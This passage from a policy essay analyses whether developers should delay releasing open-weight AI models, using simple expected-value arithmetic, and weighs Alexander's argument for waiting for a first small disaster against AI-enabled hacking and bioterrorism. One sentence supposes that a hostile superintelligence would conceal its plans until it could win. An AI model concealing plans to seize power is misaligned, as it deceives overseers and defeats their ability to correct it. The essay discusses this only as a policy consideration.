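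The result depends on publication being irreversible. Suppose the developer could withdraw the model, and a year of use would reveal the danger before it did any harm. Publishing now would bring 10 units in the first year and an expected 9 in the second, or 19 in total, and waiting would be a mistake. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open while learning more. A developer keeps most of this value after launching a closed model but gives it up by releasing open weights.

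Delays usually reveal some dangers and miss others. If a year's delay would expose a dangerous model with probability s, and never raises a false alarm, the value of waiting and then publishing unless there is a warning is

10 × (1 − 0.1s) − 200 × 0.1 × (1 − s) = 19s − 10

The delay has positive value only if s is above about 53%. At 80% it is worth 5.2 units, and at 50% the developer gains nothing by waiting. The coverage premise is a claim about s. If misuse targets are so varied that a year of tests and monitored use would probably miss the dangerous one, a long delay achieves little, and the developer must again choose between publishing now and never publishing. People who believe the strongest form of the coverage premise therefore have less reason than others to support a delay.

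A short delay can be worthwhile even if it reveals much less, because it forgoes little benefit. In this example, waiting three weeks, as Mistral did, would forgo about 0.6 units of benefit, so it would be worthwhile if it had even a 4% chance of exposing a dangerous model.

A delay can also be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything, provided the world becomes safer in the meantime. If defenders used the year to cut the possible harm from 200 units to 50, publishing afterwards would be worth 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5 units. Waiting would gain nothing unless they cut the harm by more than half.

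Waiting is not right in every case. If the chance of danger were 5% instead of 10%, publishing now would be worth 10 units, while waiting a year would be worth only 9.5, even if the year revealed for certain whether the model was dangerous. The calculation also assumes that no other developer publishes a similar model during the wait, and ensuring that requires an enforceable rule.

### Waiting for a first, smaller disaster

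Society could also let developers release model weights and learn from what happens. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), Alexander recommends something close to this. He thinks the public "hates preparing for impending threats" but reacts strongly, even excessively, after the first disaster, and cites the attacks of 11 September 2001 and COVID-19. He therefore argues that campaigners should demand action in advance only where waiting for the first disaster would be too late.

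Alexander believes that AI takeover meets this condition, because a hostile superintelligence would conceal its plans until it could win. He thinks criminal hacking does not, because although it might do billions of dollars of damage, governments would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorism is more frightening, but most bioterrorists have been incompetent. The attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists have a median death toll of zero, and familiar agents such as anthrax and ricin do not scale up to mass killing. Early help from AI might raise the toll of an anthrax campaign from one death to two, and he expects governments to panic at that point.

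His own strongest counterargument is that AI may improve too quickly for a small attack to come first. How likely this is depends on how often people attempt attacks. As an invented example, suppose serious attempts occur at random, once every five years on average, and would be noticed.

| Time between slight and enormous help | Chance of a warning at the usual rate | Chance if AI triples the number of attempts |
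|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18% | 45% |
| 3 years and 4 months | 49% | 86% |

Alexander expects AI to increase both the number of attempts and their deadliness, which the last column represents. He also thinks hacking alone would alarm governments before biology became a serious danger.

Even if the first attack gives timely warning, a ban imposed after it would stop only later releases, and everyone would keep the models already published, including the one the attacker used. Waiting is safe only if those models can't be used for a much worse attack, and people often find ways to make a model more capable after its release. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* takes the opposite view to Alexander's and warns that waiting for clear evidence of harm "could be a costly mistake".

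Much of Alexander's case is advice to campaigners. He argues that supporters of open weights are too strong to defeat in advance, and that fighting them would use up goodwill needed for more urgent causes. He also wants to give them a chance to be right, since he values what open weights might protect. Arguments about political strategy give a government little guidance on the risk of allowing a particular release.

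The months after the essay provided a partial test. Cyberattacks by people using AI rose sharply, and the PHP flaws forced emergency repairs across the internet. Governments issued warnings, but China let Moonshot publish Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and the United States let Amazon publish Ergo on 1 December. Perhaps the damage was still too small to count as the first blow. Or governments may be slower to react than Alexander expects, in which case a small disaster might not lead to any restriction before a larger one happens.
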